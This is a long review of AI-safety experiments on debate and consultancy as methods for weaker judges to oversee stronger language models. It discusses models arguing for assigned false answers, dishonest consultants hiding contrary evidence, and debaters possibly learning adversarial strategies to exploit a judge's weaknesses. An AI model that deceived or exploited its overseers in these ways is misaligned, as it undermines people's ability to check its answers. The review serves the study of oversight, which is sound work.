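More skill may not help much when the correct answer is hard to show by quotation, a problem that contributed to about a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts. For example, if the correct answer is that a character never learned a secret, the evidence is that no scene shows her learning it. A debater can't quote a missing scene, and a judge who can't read the story can't check that it's missing. This limit comes from hiding the text, so we can learn little from it about debates in which everyone can see the material.

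In consultancy, the usual problem was that a dishonest consultant quoted lines that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that contradicted it. If the judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, the judge could not tell from this whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it. In debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing line.

Judges very rarely made an invalid leap of logic. Some cases where a judge missed key evidence may also have involved failures of reasoning, and it is hard to reconstruct a judge's thinking from a short explanation. Still, most wrong verdicts came from what the debaters showed or failed to show the judge. The stories seldom seem to have required reasoning that the judges couldn't follow.

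### How much of the gap does debate close?

Researchers often summarise results like these as the gap recovered, the share of the distance between a low baseline and a high reference score that a method closes. For the model judge, the low baseline is its accuracy with only the question and answers, and the high reference is its accuracy with the full story:

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 ≈ 62%

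The same calculation gives about 13% for consultancy. Khan and colleagues report about 60% for debate on a larger set of 400 questions, so the result doesn't depend on the 47 questions they also gave to people.

GPT-4-Turbo was the judge at both ends of this scale, and its score rose from 48% to 92.5% only because it was given the story. The 62% therefore measures how much of the benefit of reading several thousand words a judge can get from a transcript of at most 900. That result is impressive, because half of the transcript comes from a debater arguing for the wrong answer. But it measures how well debate passes on information, and a judge less capable than the debaters might recover much less.

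The corresponding figure for people is very uncertain. Khan and colleagues didn't test human judges with the full story. They instead cite the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues reported for people who read the QuALITY texts without a time limit. With that reference, debate would recover (88 − 60) / (89 − 60), or about 97% of the gap, and would seem almost as good as reading the story.

The judges' scores can't fairly be compared with the 89% from the QuALITY study, because people in that study chose from four answers and the judges chose from two. The 89% also includes hard questions that Khan and colleagues later removed because some careful readers had got them wrong. Khan and colleagues treat 89% as a lower bound for what people could achieve with the text.

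With the careful readers' 100% on the remaining questions as the reference, debate would recover 70% of the gap. That reference is probably too high, since new readers would likely make a few mistakes on the same questions. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% for their own selection of questions by asking the debaters, who had read the stories, whether the official answers were correct. They add that the true ceiling could be higher, because debaters could sometimes guess the intended answer even when they disagreed with it. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy with the full story is also 92.5%, but this is a coincidence.

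The low end of the human scale is uncertain too. The judges could not see a question twice, so Khan and colleagues measured the 60% on 24 questions that were not among the 47 in the final test. A difference in difficulty between the two sets could explain some of the gap between 60% and 88%, but probably not most of it.

### What a judge with no story can tell us

The model judge's 48% is about what a coin flip would get. Almost any relevant, genuine excerpt will improve on this. In the earlier example of Mara and the beacon, a judge who had seen only her whispered plea for the liner to turn back would probably have chosen the correct answer without a debate.

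When the text is hidden, a debate score above the direct-answering score shows that some useful information reached the judge, but not that the exchange of arguments helped. The random-pixel baseline in Irving and colleagues' digit game was stricter than direct answering. For stories, a comparable baseline would be a judge who read a few hundred words of relevant passages chosen by a search program or a neutral reader. To beat that baseline, debate would have to find better evidence or make the evidence easier to interpret.

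Neither experiment's main results include such a judge. The closest test is the trial in which GPT-4-Turbo judges saw only the debaters' quotations and did better than when they also saw the arguments. But the debaters chose those quotations to win, so competition may have helped bring out the right passages.

Comparing debate with consultancy is a better test of what the opponent contributes. The judge gets verified quotations in both formats, and Khan and colleagues gave both the same 900-word limit, so neither a longer transcript nor access to quotations can explain the gap between 54% and 76%. The gap does depend on the kind of consultant, and half of the consultants in these experiments have to defend something false.

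### A consultant forced to lie

A person who gave GPT-4-Turbo the story and believed its answers to these questions would be right about 92.5% of the time. That is more often than the human judges were right after debates.

Trust isn't a method of oversight, though, because it fails as soon as a model has a reason to deceive. The randomly assigned consultant is meant to simulate that failure.

Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that forcing the consultant to defend a random answer is usually a poor way to use an untrusted model, and that debate should have to beat a stronger baseline. In his version of open consultancy, developers train the model to convince the judge of whichever answer it picks, and users then accept that answer. If true answers are easier to argue for, a model that wants to convince the judge will choose them, even if it would otherwise prefer to deceive.

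Suppose a judge believes a consultant 80% of the time when it defends the correct answer and 60% of the time when it defends the wrong one. If answers are assigned at random, the judge will be right in 80% of the cases where the consultant defends the correct answer and 40% of those where it defends the wrong one, or 60% overall. A consultant that knows these odds and can choose its answer will always defend the correct one, because it is more likely to be believed. The judge's accuracy then rises to 80%, even though the judge is no better at telling truth from falsehood.

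Roger also describes a case in which debate fails. The judge reads only Spanish, the expert doesn't know this, and most of the evidence is in other languages. Two debaters would usually quote evidence the judge couldn't read, so the judge would be right only slightly more than half the time. A consultant trying to be convincing would still do best by defending the correct answer every time, in case the judge could read the evidence. Roger gave a 70% probability that trained open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

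The argument depends on true answers being more convincing than false ones when the judge hears only one side. Akbir Khan, the lead author of the experiments with GPT-4-Turbo, disputes this. He points out that he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who heard either one alone might accept it. Khan thinks debate gets its strength from making the judge hear both arguments and compare them. When the false argument is more convincing, an open consultant will reliably choose the wrong answer.

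Another of the debate experimenters defended the even odds in reply to Roger. The experimenter argued that if a model is right 90% of the time, people can be right 90% of the time by accepting all its answers without supervision, which makes it hard to see what any method of supervision adds. Starting from 50% makes the method's effect visible. The experimenter also argued that open consultancy can only be fairly compared with a form of debate in which models choose their answers too. Roger accepted that ordinary consultancy is useful for developing a debate method, but still thought researchers asking how best to use untrusted experts should compare debate with the best alternative.

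Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confirmation Bias* that random assignment also leaves out the trust people develop in a model through ordinary use. Judges who know that a consultant is wrong half the time have reason to be suspicious, but people who learn that a model is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes. They therefore recommend testing whether a method of oversight does better than deferring to the model.

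It can be hard for debate to beat simpler methods. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, with no hidden text. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could chat with it were right 69% of the time. Other participants also read one argument for each answer and were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone. Recchia and colleagues add that neither they nor Kenton and colleagues could reliably beat even a simple form of open consultancy, in which nobody trains the model to be convincing.

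Debate's advantage over consultancy in the hidden-text experiments is evidence that an opponent protects the judge from a dishonest adviser. It doesn't show whether debate is better than letting the adviser choose which answer to argue for, especially if the adviser is usually honest.

### The dispute over the abstract

Khan and colleagues announced their results on an online forum with an abstract saying that debate "consistently helps" both models and people answer questions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented that he liked the paper but thought this claim was overstated. He thought the abstract should have specified that the result was for QuALITY, with debaters who knew more than the judges but were otherwise of similar ability. He wrote that future models might differ from their supervisors in this way, but that this was far from certain.

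Greenblatt also thought that, since debate had not worked in other settings, readers should conclude that the researchers had found a case where it worked well, not that they had picked an interesting task and then discovered that debate worked on it. He suggested physics questions as a more natural test, with a weaker model as the judge and that model's own attempt at the problem as the baseline. He still considered the researchers' choices reasonable, and he suspected that debate failed without a hidden text because the models of the time weren't capable enough.

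One author agreed that the abstract needed more caution. The revised version limits the finding to QuALITY and describes the judges as lacking the information but "otherwise as capable". The title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, still has no such limit.

In the same reply, the author said that debate helped GPT-4-Turbo a lot as a judge, helped Claude 2.1 only slightly, and did not clearly help GPT-3.5. The failed trials without a hidden text had lasted only a few weeks. The author also acknowledged that the link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges had been tested only on QuALITY.

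The author then suggested a test of debate. Once GPT-5 was available, researchers could have it debate with GPT-4 as the judge, on tasks where GPT-5 was much better, and show both models the same material. If the debates didn't make GPT-4 more accurate than it was on its own, the author would become less confident in debate.

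## Missing information and missing ability

In a hidden-text debate, the judge is at a disadvantage only because the experimenters have withheld the story, and sharing it would remove the disadvantage. But people who supervise a superhuman system might have every document the system used and still be unable to tell whether its conclusions are right.

In an information asymmetry, the debaters have facts the judge lacks, and giving the judge those facts would close the gap. A capability gap remains even when the judge sees the same material as the debaters. So even if debate can make up for a judge's missing facts, it may not help at all when the judge lacks ability.

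### The hand-over test

To find out which gap a judge faces, give the judge everything the debaters can see, with time to read it, and measure how well the judge then answers without a debate. Let *D* be the debaters' own accuracy on the questions, *J*₀ the judge's accuracy without the material, and *J*₁ the judge's accuracy after reading it. The gap then divides as follows:

*D* − *J*₀ = (*J*₁ − *J*₀) + (*D* − *J*₁)

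*J*₁ − *J*₀ comes from missing information, and *D* − *J*₁ comes from missing ability. In the main experiments of Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, so a judge with the story was in the same position as the debaters. *D* therefore equalled *J*₁, so the whole gap, *D* − *J*₀, came from missing information.

The information available to debaters must include what they remember from training. A model that learned the contents of a chemistry textbook in training has an information advantage over a judge who never read one, even though nobody hid the book. Carro and colleagues hid no text in their experiments and recruited people who weren't experts in the scientific and technical topics under debate. One topic was supersonic aircraft. A judge who believes that none ever existed will tend to think that US policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually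 restricted an existing market. The judge could correct this mistake in minutes by reading an encyclopedia article, so on that question they lack information more than ability.

### Four judges

A judge in the QuALITY experiments hasn't read the short science-fiction story being debated. Given the story and half an hour, the judge would very likely do about as well as the debaters, because the experimenters excluded questions that some careful readers got wrong with the text in front of them. Those questions might have revealed a capability gap.

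Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the debaters could close the information gap by quoting until they had revealed the whole story. The gap remains only because judges lose points for extra rounds. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and the two debaters could together quote 500 characters per round, so revealing a whole story would take about 55 rounds. A judge who waited that long would score below −2.5 even if certain of the correct answer, compared with −1 for an immediate 50–50 answer.

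A judge who reads only English and is given the story in Hungarian has the whole text but can't understand it. Strictly, this is a capability gap, since more time with the text wouldn't help, but a translation would close it without improving the judge's reasoning. Without a trusted translator, the judge would have to rely on the debaters to translate passages and challenge each other's translations. A quote checker could confirm that a Hungarian sentence is in the story, but not that it means what a debater claims. This judge would have less protection than the judges in the QuALITY experiments, who could read every verified quotation themselves.

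Suppose a competent programmer has an hour to decide whether a program of a million lines contains a security hole. The programmer can open any file and would understand any single line. At one line per second, reading the whole program would take about 278 hours, so the programmer could read only 0.36% of it in an hour. The result of the test therefore depends on how much time counts as enough. Given several months, the programmer might find the hole alone. Within the hour, debaters could help by pointing to the lines that matter, much as they do with a story. But some security holes arise from how distant parts of a program interact, and each part may look harmless by itself.

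The clearest capability gap among the four cases is that of a judge with school mathematics who has to assess a research-level proof. This judge could reread every page for a year without learning whether the proof is valid. Pointing out the crucial line wouldn't help, because the judge can't tell whether it follows from the line before. Several years of study might close the gap, but only by giving the judge a mathematician's ability.

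### Where the line blurs

A text that is too long to read creates both problems. The judge lacks the facts on the unread pages because there isn't time to read them. The judge in Irving and colleagues' complexity argument is also short of time, and could count the primes without any debaters if its running time were unlimited. It is more like the hurried programmer than the judge with school mathematics, so even the theory doesn't cover a judge who lacks the necessary concepts.

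This overlap is a good reason to take hidden stories seriously as a model of oversight. A hidden story could stand for an archive that no supervisor has time to read. Michael and colleagues' judges usually reached the right answer after seeing a few percent of the story. The researchers consider this promising for questions that draw on much larger bodies of knowledge. Theorists also study how little of the material a judge needs to inspect.

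A supervisor with an archive can open it at any page and check the context of a quotation. Parrish and colleagues' judges could do the same with the story, and the debaters' arguments didn't help them, although access to the story may not be the only reason. Hiding a text from a judge may not be equivalent to giving the judge a text they can't finish.

The kind of gap also depends on what material exists. Kenton and colleagues used two versions of the GPQA science questions. In the first, only the debaters have an article that explains the answer. In the second, nobody has an article. A judge who is stuck may need only the article in the first version, but has to work out the answer in the second.

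*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a similar continuum in the governance of AI systems. A diligent reader can in principle follow a human judge's 200-page opinion, though it may be hard, because reader and judge share a cognitive architecture. Outsiders routinely evaluate central banks and public health authorities. The paper calls the asymmetries in these cases bounded. An asymmetry becomes radical when overseers can no longer independently evaluate the system well enough for the checks on it to work. There is no sharp threshold between bounded and radical asymmetries.

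### Why accuracy can't tell the gaps apart

It is tempting to measure ability by how often someone gets the answer right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, build this into their formal definition. The judge and each of the two models advising it have a capability, κ, and their accuracy without help is an increasing function of it:

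Acc = *f*(κ)

A capability asymmetry exists if the judge's κ is lower than the stronger adviser's, and it is strong if the judge's κ is lower than both advisers'. Because *f* is increasing, ranking participants by capability gives the same order as ranking them by baseline accuracy.

This definition is reasonable for their experiments, which use expert-level benchmarks and let the judge see the whole question. It doesn't work for hidden-text debates. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose from 48% to 92.5% when it was given the story, so the definition would count it as far more capable with the story than without it.

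The definition would also lead to a false prediction. Jiang and colleagues assume that as a judge's capability falls to zero, its choice between two answers approaches a coin flip. Under the definition, a judge whose unaided answers are no better than guesses would seem to have almost no capability, so it should still be guessing after a debate. GPT-4-Turbo without the story was such a judge, but it chose correctly after 76% of debates because it could already weigh evidence and the debaters gave it some.

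A weak model that guesses the answer to a physics problem because it can't do the mathematics might also be right 48% of the time, but a debate would present it with two derivations that it can't check. Debate is likely to help one judge more than the other, but the baseline scores wouldn't show this. To tell the two judges apart, an experimenter needs *J*₁, the accuracy after reading the material.

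Carro and colleagues used benchmark scores more broadly, choosing Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater because it outperformed the judge models across standard benchmarks. They concede that the measure is limited, but argue that it reflects a wider notion of ability than a single advantage such as a private text or access to tools. Averaging over many benchmarks makes it less likely that one missing fact explains the gap between debater and judge, but the scores still combine what a model knows with what it can work out.

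### From a hidden story to a superhuman system

To conclude from hidden-text experiments that debate would help people supervise superhuman systems, one has to accept four premises:

1. A judge who lacks ability depends on the debaters in the same way as a judge who lacks a text.
2. The dispute reduces to pieces that the judge can check.
3. The honest debater can find the decisive piece.
4. Pressure to win favours true answers over false ones.

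Hiding a text makes each premise easier to satisfy, so success with hidden texts is only partial evidence that the premises hold elsewhere.

A judge who hasn't read the story knows that they have to rely on the debaters for facts. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges began close to 50–50, so they had no opinion to defend. A judge who sees the whole problem but lacks ability may be confident in a wrong answer and stick to it instead of following the arguments. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the debaters' skill may have mattered more when the text was hidden because judges depended on them more. A judge also depends on the debaters when the problem is far beyond the judge's ability, and needs more from them. The judge in the QuALITY experiments needs debaters to find the evidence but can interpret it alone, while the judge with school mathematics also needs them to explain what the evidence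 means.

In a hidden-text debate, the pieces the judge can check are verified quotations, which any competent reader can understand. The players in Irving and colleagues' original game went further, narrowing the dispute until the judge had to settle only one small claim. Khan and colleagues note that their version is less strict because the judge weighs the full transcript. Their results therefore provide little evidence that debaters can break a long chain of reasoning into steps that a less capable judge could check.

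Michael and colleagues warn that on some questions, both debaters' best strategy may produce arguments too complex for the judge to understand. They hope judges would then stay uncertain instead of confidently choosing the wrong answer, but their own judges were overconfident when they felt most sure. Even with short speeches about a story, judges missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the debates they got wrong.

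Finding the decisive piece is also easier in a short story. The honest debater can search the whole text, and the questions were chosen so that careful readers had already found the answers there. Even so, honest debaters often missed the best quotation. In the million-line program, an honest debater has to find the security hole if there is one, and answer every false alarm its opponent raises if there is none. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to questions that need much more evidence, such as scientific questions that require quoting the published literature.

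The persuasiveness tournament measured whether pressure to win favours the truth, and on QuALITY it seemed to. But the correct side had advantages. Neither debater could change the story, and the quote checker exposed invented lines. When a story's careful readers all agree on an answer, the story usually contains better evidence for that answer than for its rival. But if a judge can't interpret the evidence, a false explanation might work as well for a debater as a true one.

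The debaters in these experiments may also have been poor liars. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their human debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or abandoned them too early. Judges' high accuracy would then be partly due to the liars' mistakes.

A debater might also learn its judge's weaknesses. Dan Valentine, who ran the human experiments for Khan and colleagues, reported that when the team gave GPT-4 the transcripts from Michael and colleagues' human debaters, it judged more accurately after debates than after consultancies. But those debaters had been writing for human judges. Valentine expected people who knew their judge was a language model to try many strange adversarial strategies, and he wouldn't have been surprised if more persuasive debaters then no longer led to more accurate judges. He didn't think this would count heavily against debate, because language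 models were much more vulnerable to such attacks than people. Experiments that hide a story from the judge can't show whether people would have comparable weaknesses when facing a superhuman debater.

### The case for hiding the text

Khan and colleagues hid the text from the judge, which made the judge rely on the debaters. Otherwise, the experiment might have measured what the judge already knew more than what the debate added.

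Hiding the text also lets researchers use the best available model as the judge. A weak judge may choose the wrong answer because the debate was misleading or because it couldn't follow the debate. The second explanation is less likely with a strong judge. GPT-4-Turbo also separated good and bad debaters more widely in its ratings than weaker judges did, which made it easier to see whether a change to the method had any effect. The eventual supervisors would be people, who can follow an argument about a short story, so a strong model without the story may resemble them more than a weak model with it.

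Supervisors of superhuman systems will lack information too. Michael and colleagues note that language models can draw on far more material than any one person knows. The stories in their experiments are much too long to fit into a debate, and they think hard scientific questions share this feature. If an AI system's main advantage over its supervisors is that it has read far more, a hidden text represents the problem fairly well.

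Khan and colleagues describe access to information as only one way future models may be stronger. Michael and colleagues say it isn't clear how their results would extend to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning and persuasion.

### The case for testing many abilities

Kenton and colleagues describe the judge in hidden-text debates as "artificially" limited. They expect superhuman systems to differ from people in many ways, including mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so the gap between debaters and judge in experiments should ideally come from various abilities, not only from information asymmetry. They add that hidden texts make it hard to fully evaluate the advantages that theory predicts for debate.

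To cover more of these abilities, they chose nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also their main debater.

Some of the best evidence from debate experiments comes from tasks that hid a text from the judge. Every judge model was most accurate when it read the article itself. If a judge lacks only a text that someone could provide, providing it works better than debate. People would need debate most when giving the judge the material isn't enough.

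Gemma 7B was more accurate with the article than without it, but judging a debate about the article brought no such improvement. Judging between two opposing advocates may therefore take more ability than reading the source. Khan and colleagues saw a similar effect with their hidden stories. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate as a judge when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate. In both experiments, strong and weak judges lacked the same texts, so the differences in their accuracy came largely from the models themselves. A judge who lacks both information and ability may get much less from debate than one who lacks only information. These were weak models, however, and human supervisors may be much better at following an argument.

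Jiang and colleagues go further and call information asymmetry "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry". They argue that people find it easier to notice a logical inconsistency than to make up for a complete lack of knowledge, and that even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a sufficiently sophisticated lie. This objection is strong when the judge resembles the one with only school mathematics, but weaker when a supervisor could understand every page of an archive and just lacks the time to read it.

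### Valentine's proposed test

Valentine proposed the test with GPT-5 as debater, GPT-4 as judge and nothing hidden. If it failed, he wrote, "that would be an update against debate for me." He considered hidden information a good setup for the models available at the time. But he thought getting accurate verdicts from a weaker judge was much closer to the purpose of debate than using one model in every role to improve its own answers.

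The team's early trials had mostly taken that second form. Valentine thought the transcript mostly added noise when GPT-4 already answered well by itself, and that the debaters had been too weak to help on questions it answered badly. Stronger debaters might help with those questions if the judge could still follow them. Valentine also thought a judge needed to be at least as capable as GPT-4.

The test approximates a capability gap much better than a hidden story does, but it needs a control for knowledge. GPT-5 might do better than GPT-4 partly because it knows more, even when both models see the same question. Experimenters could add a condition in which GPT-4 reads a neutral summary of the relevant facts, with no argument for either answer. If the summary helped GPT-4 as much as the debate did, the debate might only have given it information.

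A failure could have several causes. Kenton and colleagues suspect that standard fine-tuning prepares models better for answering questions directly than for judging debates, so GPT-4 might do badly because the task was unfamiliar, and training it to judge might help. A success would show that debate can work across one generation of models, but not that it can work across a much larger gap. The models that count as weak also change quickly. By 2026, Carro and colleagues were using GPT-5.2 as one of their judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the stronger debater, although they acknowledge that the gap between judge and debater was smaller for judges of this kind than for people.

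## Debates in which the judge sees the whole question

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used the same models to run debates with hidden texts and debates with nothing hidden. Comparing the two shows how much debate's success depends on hiding the text from the judge.

### Nine tasks and four judges

On three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. One used the QuALITY stories. Another, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a model may be able to answer those questions from memory. In the third, the article was an expert's explanation of the answer to a GPQA science question.

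Everyone saw the same question and the same two answers on five tasks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA without the explanation, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and PrOntoQA (logic puzzles). A PrOntoQA puzzle lists simple statements, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a conclusion follows from them. To make a wrong answer, Kenton and colleagues swapped "is" and "is not" throughout the correct chain of reasoning. The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions about images, which the judge could also see.

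Each task contributed 128 questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 was both the debater and the consultant, and debates lasted three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. When nothing was hidden, Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the model it judged, so only the results from the other three judges are evidence about supervising a stronger model.

### With and without a missing article

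Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on all tasks, although the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the difference on the image questions was statistically significant. The comparison with direct answering depended on the task and the judge. In the table, judges who answer directly are not given the article.

| Judge | Article hidden: debate compared with direct answering | Text questions, nothing hidden: debate compared with direct answering |
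|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, where Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates. They conclude that debate helped little or not at all when nothing was hidden. Only GPT-3.5 improved among the four judges, and two of the others did worse, so its improvement is weak evidence that debate helped. In the tasks that hid an article from the judge, giving the judge the article worked best.

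Most changes to the format made little difference. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and about as accurate when debaters wrote a single draft as when they chose the best of four. Kenton and colleagues call both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, because choosing among drafts is a rough substitute for training and later rounds let debaters answer each other. They add that trained debaters might learn to use those rounds better.

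Asking judges to reason step by step before their verdict either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. The researchers suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

### Mistakes in the judge's reasoning

The team also read 24 debates with nothing hidden in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge hadn't used this.

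The other twelve came from TruthfulQA and had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in another two, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. One was due to a logical error, and one required outside information to settle.

By contrast, judges rarely made errors of logic in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, perhaps partly because those judges were human. In the logic puzzles, the judge was given the decisive point and still got the answer wrong, a weakness that hidden stories rarely test. A better honest debater might therefore not have helped.

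### Letting the model pick its answer

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy and its counterpart, open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and its opponent has to defend the other. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then used only the existing consultancies and debates in which it had been assigned the answer it had given.

The model preferred the correct answer for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. A judge who always agreed with the model would have been right at the same rates.

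In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the model when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the correct one. In open debate, they were slightly less accurate when the model was right but much better at noticing when it was wrong. When the article was hidden, judges were more accurate overall after open consultancy than after open debate. With nothing hidden, the two methods were roughly equal when Gemini Pro 1.5 was the judge, but weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

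An invented example shows why debate might still be preferable for training. Out of 100 answers from a model, 84 are right and 16 are wrong. After open consultancies, a judge accepts 76 of the right answers and 13 of the wrong ones, so 79 verdicts are correct. After open debates, the judge accepts 67 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so 76 verdicts are correct. Debate is less accurate overall, but it rewards about half as many wrong answers. It also withholds reward from 17 right answers instead of 8. Whether debate is preferable depends on how harmful it is to reward a wrong answer.

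### Stronger debaters, slightly better verdicts

Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters to see whether Khan and colleagues' finding about persuasive debaters extended to other tasks. The debaters were the four judge models and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose from four drafts. The team sampled 512 debates between these debaters, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge.

All five debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. Judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters when the article was hidden, but when nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy changed little. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker overall than in Khan and colleagues' tournament, and Kenton and colleagues think the tournament's result may not extend reliably beyond QuALITY.

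These debates consisted only of opening arguments, written simultaneously, so no debater could respond to its opponent. They therefore measure how well a model can present a case but not how well it can expose a lie.

Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic about debate because nobody had trained the debaters to win or the judges to assess debates. RLHF may also have made the debaters worse at defending false answers. These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about trained debate from the results, but the benefit in these experiments was still small or absent.

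### A proposer and a critic

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested newer models in a format where no model has to defend an assigned answer. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether the solution is right and argues for its view. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, in which only the proposer argues.

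The problems were 976 programming exercises from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer an abstract rule and use it to produce a grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a grid only if every cell was right. The judge saw everything except the hidden tests and the correct grids.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts almost everything. F1 is calculated separately for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Precision is the share of solutions with a given label that deserve it, and recall is the share of solutions deserving the label that receive it. Then:

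F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

macro-F1 = (F1 for "correct" + F1 for "incorrect") / 2

If 70 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100, the judge is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.41.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone by debater / judge | Debate minus open consultancy, points of macro-F1 (95% interval) |
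|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

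Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs. For the other two, the researchers can't rule out gains smaller than about three to five points.

The result for the first pair depended on the judge's instructions, which told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example. With simpler instructions, the judge did better after consultancies, and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues regard this as the safer estimate. With it, the gains for the three pairs range from about 7 to 16 points.

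On these pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions after debates than after consultancies. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate reduced this error. Here, however, judges rejected about as many right solutions after debates as after consultancies.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Models are often better at checking a solution than at producing one, but that doesn't always make them useful critics. Debate helped in only three of the five model pairs, although the stronger model was better at checking than at solving in all five. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separated the successes from the failures.

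One requirement is that the critic classify solutions better than the judge does when the judge sees only the problem and the solution. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points better in the pair with Qwen3-4B, so neither critic could help its judge much.

The other condition is that the judge checks the criticism instead of just trusting or summarising it. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairs, it had done so in at least 88% of the reviewed verdicts after both consultancies and debates. With gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% after consultancies to 31% after debates, and with Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%.

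In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a programming problem in which checking worked. The task was to build a rooted tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. A node's subtree consists of that node and everything below it. The total is smallest, at 2*n* − 1, when every other node is attached directly to the root, because the root's subtree has size *n* and the other *n* − 1 subtrees each have size 1. The proposer's program only checked whether *s* was less than *n*.

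Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the lower bound and gave a case where the program would fail. The judge worked out the bound for itself and tested *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because the smallest total is 5. It then rejected the program. The judge only had to check a small example that it hadn't thought of, rather than solve the problem.

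In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks showing the program handling this case separately, but the program had no such step and would have printed 4. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. It had the right argument and failed to use it, as happened with the logic puzzles in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

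This makes it less clear why asking judges to reason step by step didn't help in the 2024 experiments. A judge's own reasoning helps if it tests the critic's claim accurately, but not if the judge makes up a check or ignores the claim. Telling a weak model to reason doesn't determine which of these it will do.

The two conditions are plausible, but five model pairs are too few to establish them as a general rule. Both held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell whether one matters more. The pairs also differed in overall ability, and none was tested on both kinds of problem. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis and recommend checking them on a sample of problems before relying on debate.

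### Rebuttals added nothing

On the successful pairs, judges did just as well when they saw only the solution and the critic's opening argument. Their verdicts matched those from the full debates 94–99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues suggest that for just labeling solutions, one independent critique is a substitute for debate that uses fewer resources. They leave open whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

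The critic contributed more than extra text. In a preliminary test on code, the researchers replaced the single consultant with two, each defending its own solution. The second consultant made no significant difference with Qwen3.5-35B as judge and lowered Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

The critic helped less when the judge was more capable. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, macro-F1 after consultancies rose from 0.69 to 0.81. After debates it was about 0.84 with either judge, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. When they also used the simpler instructions, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

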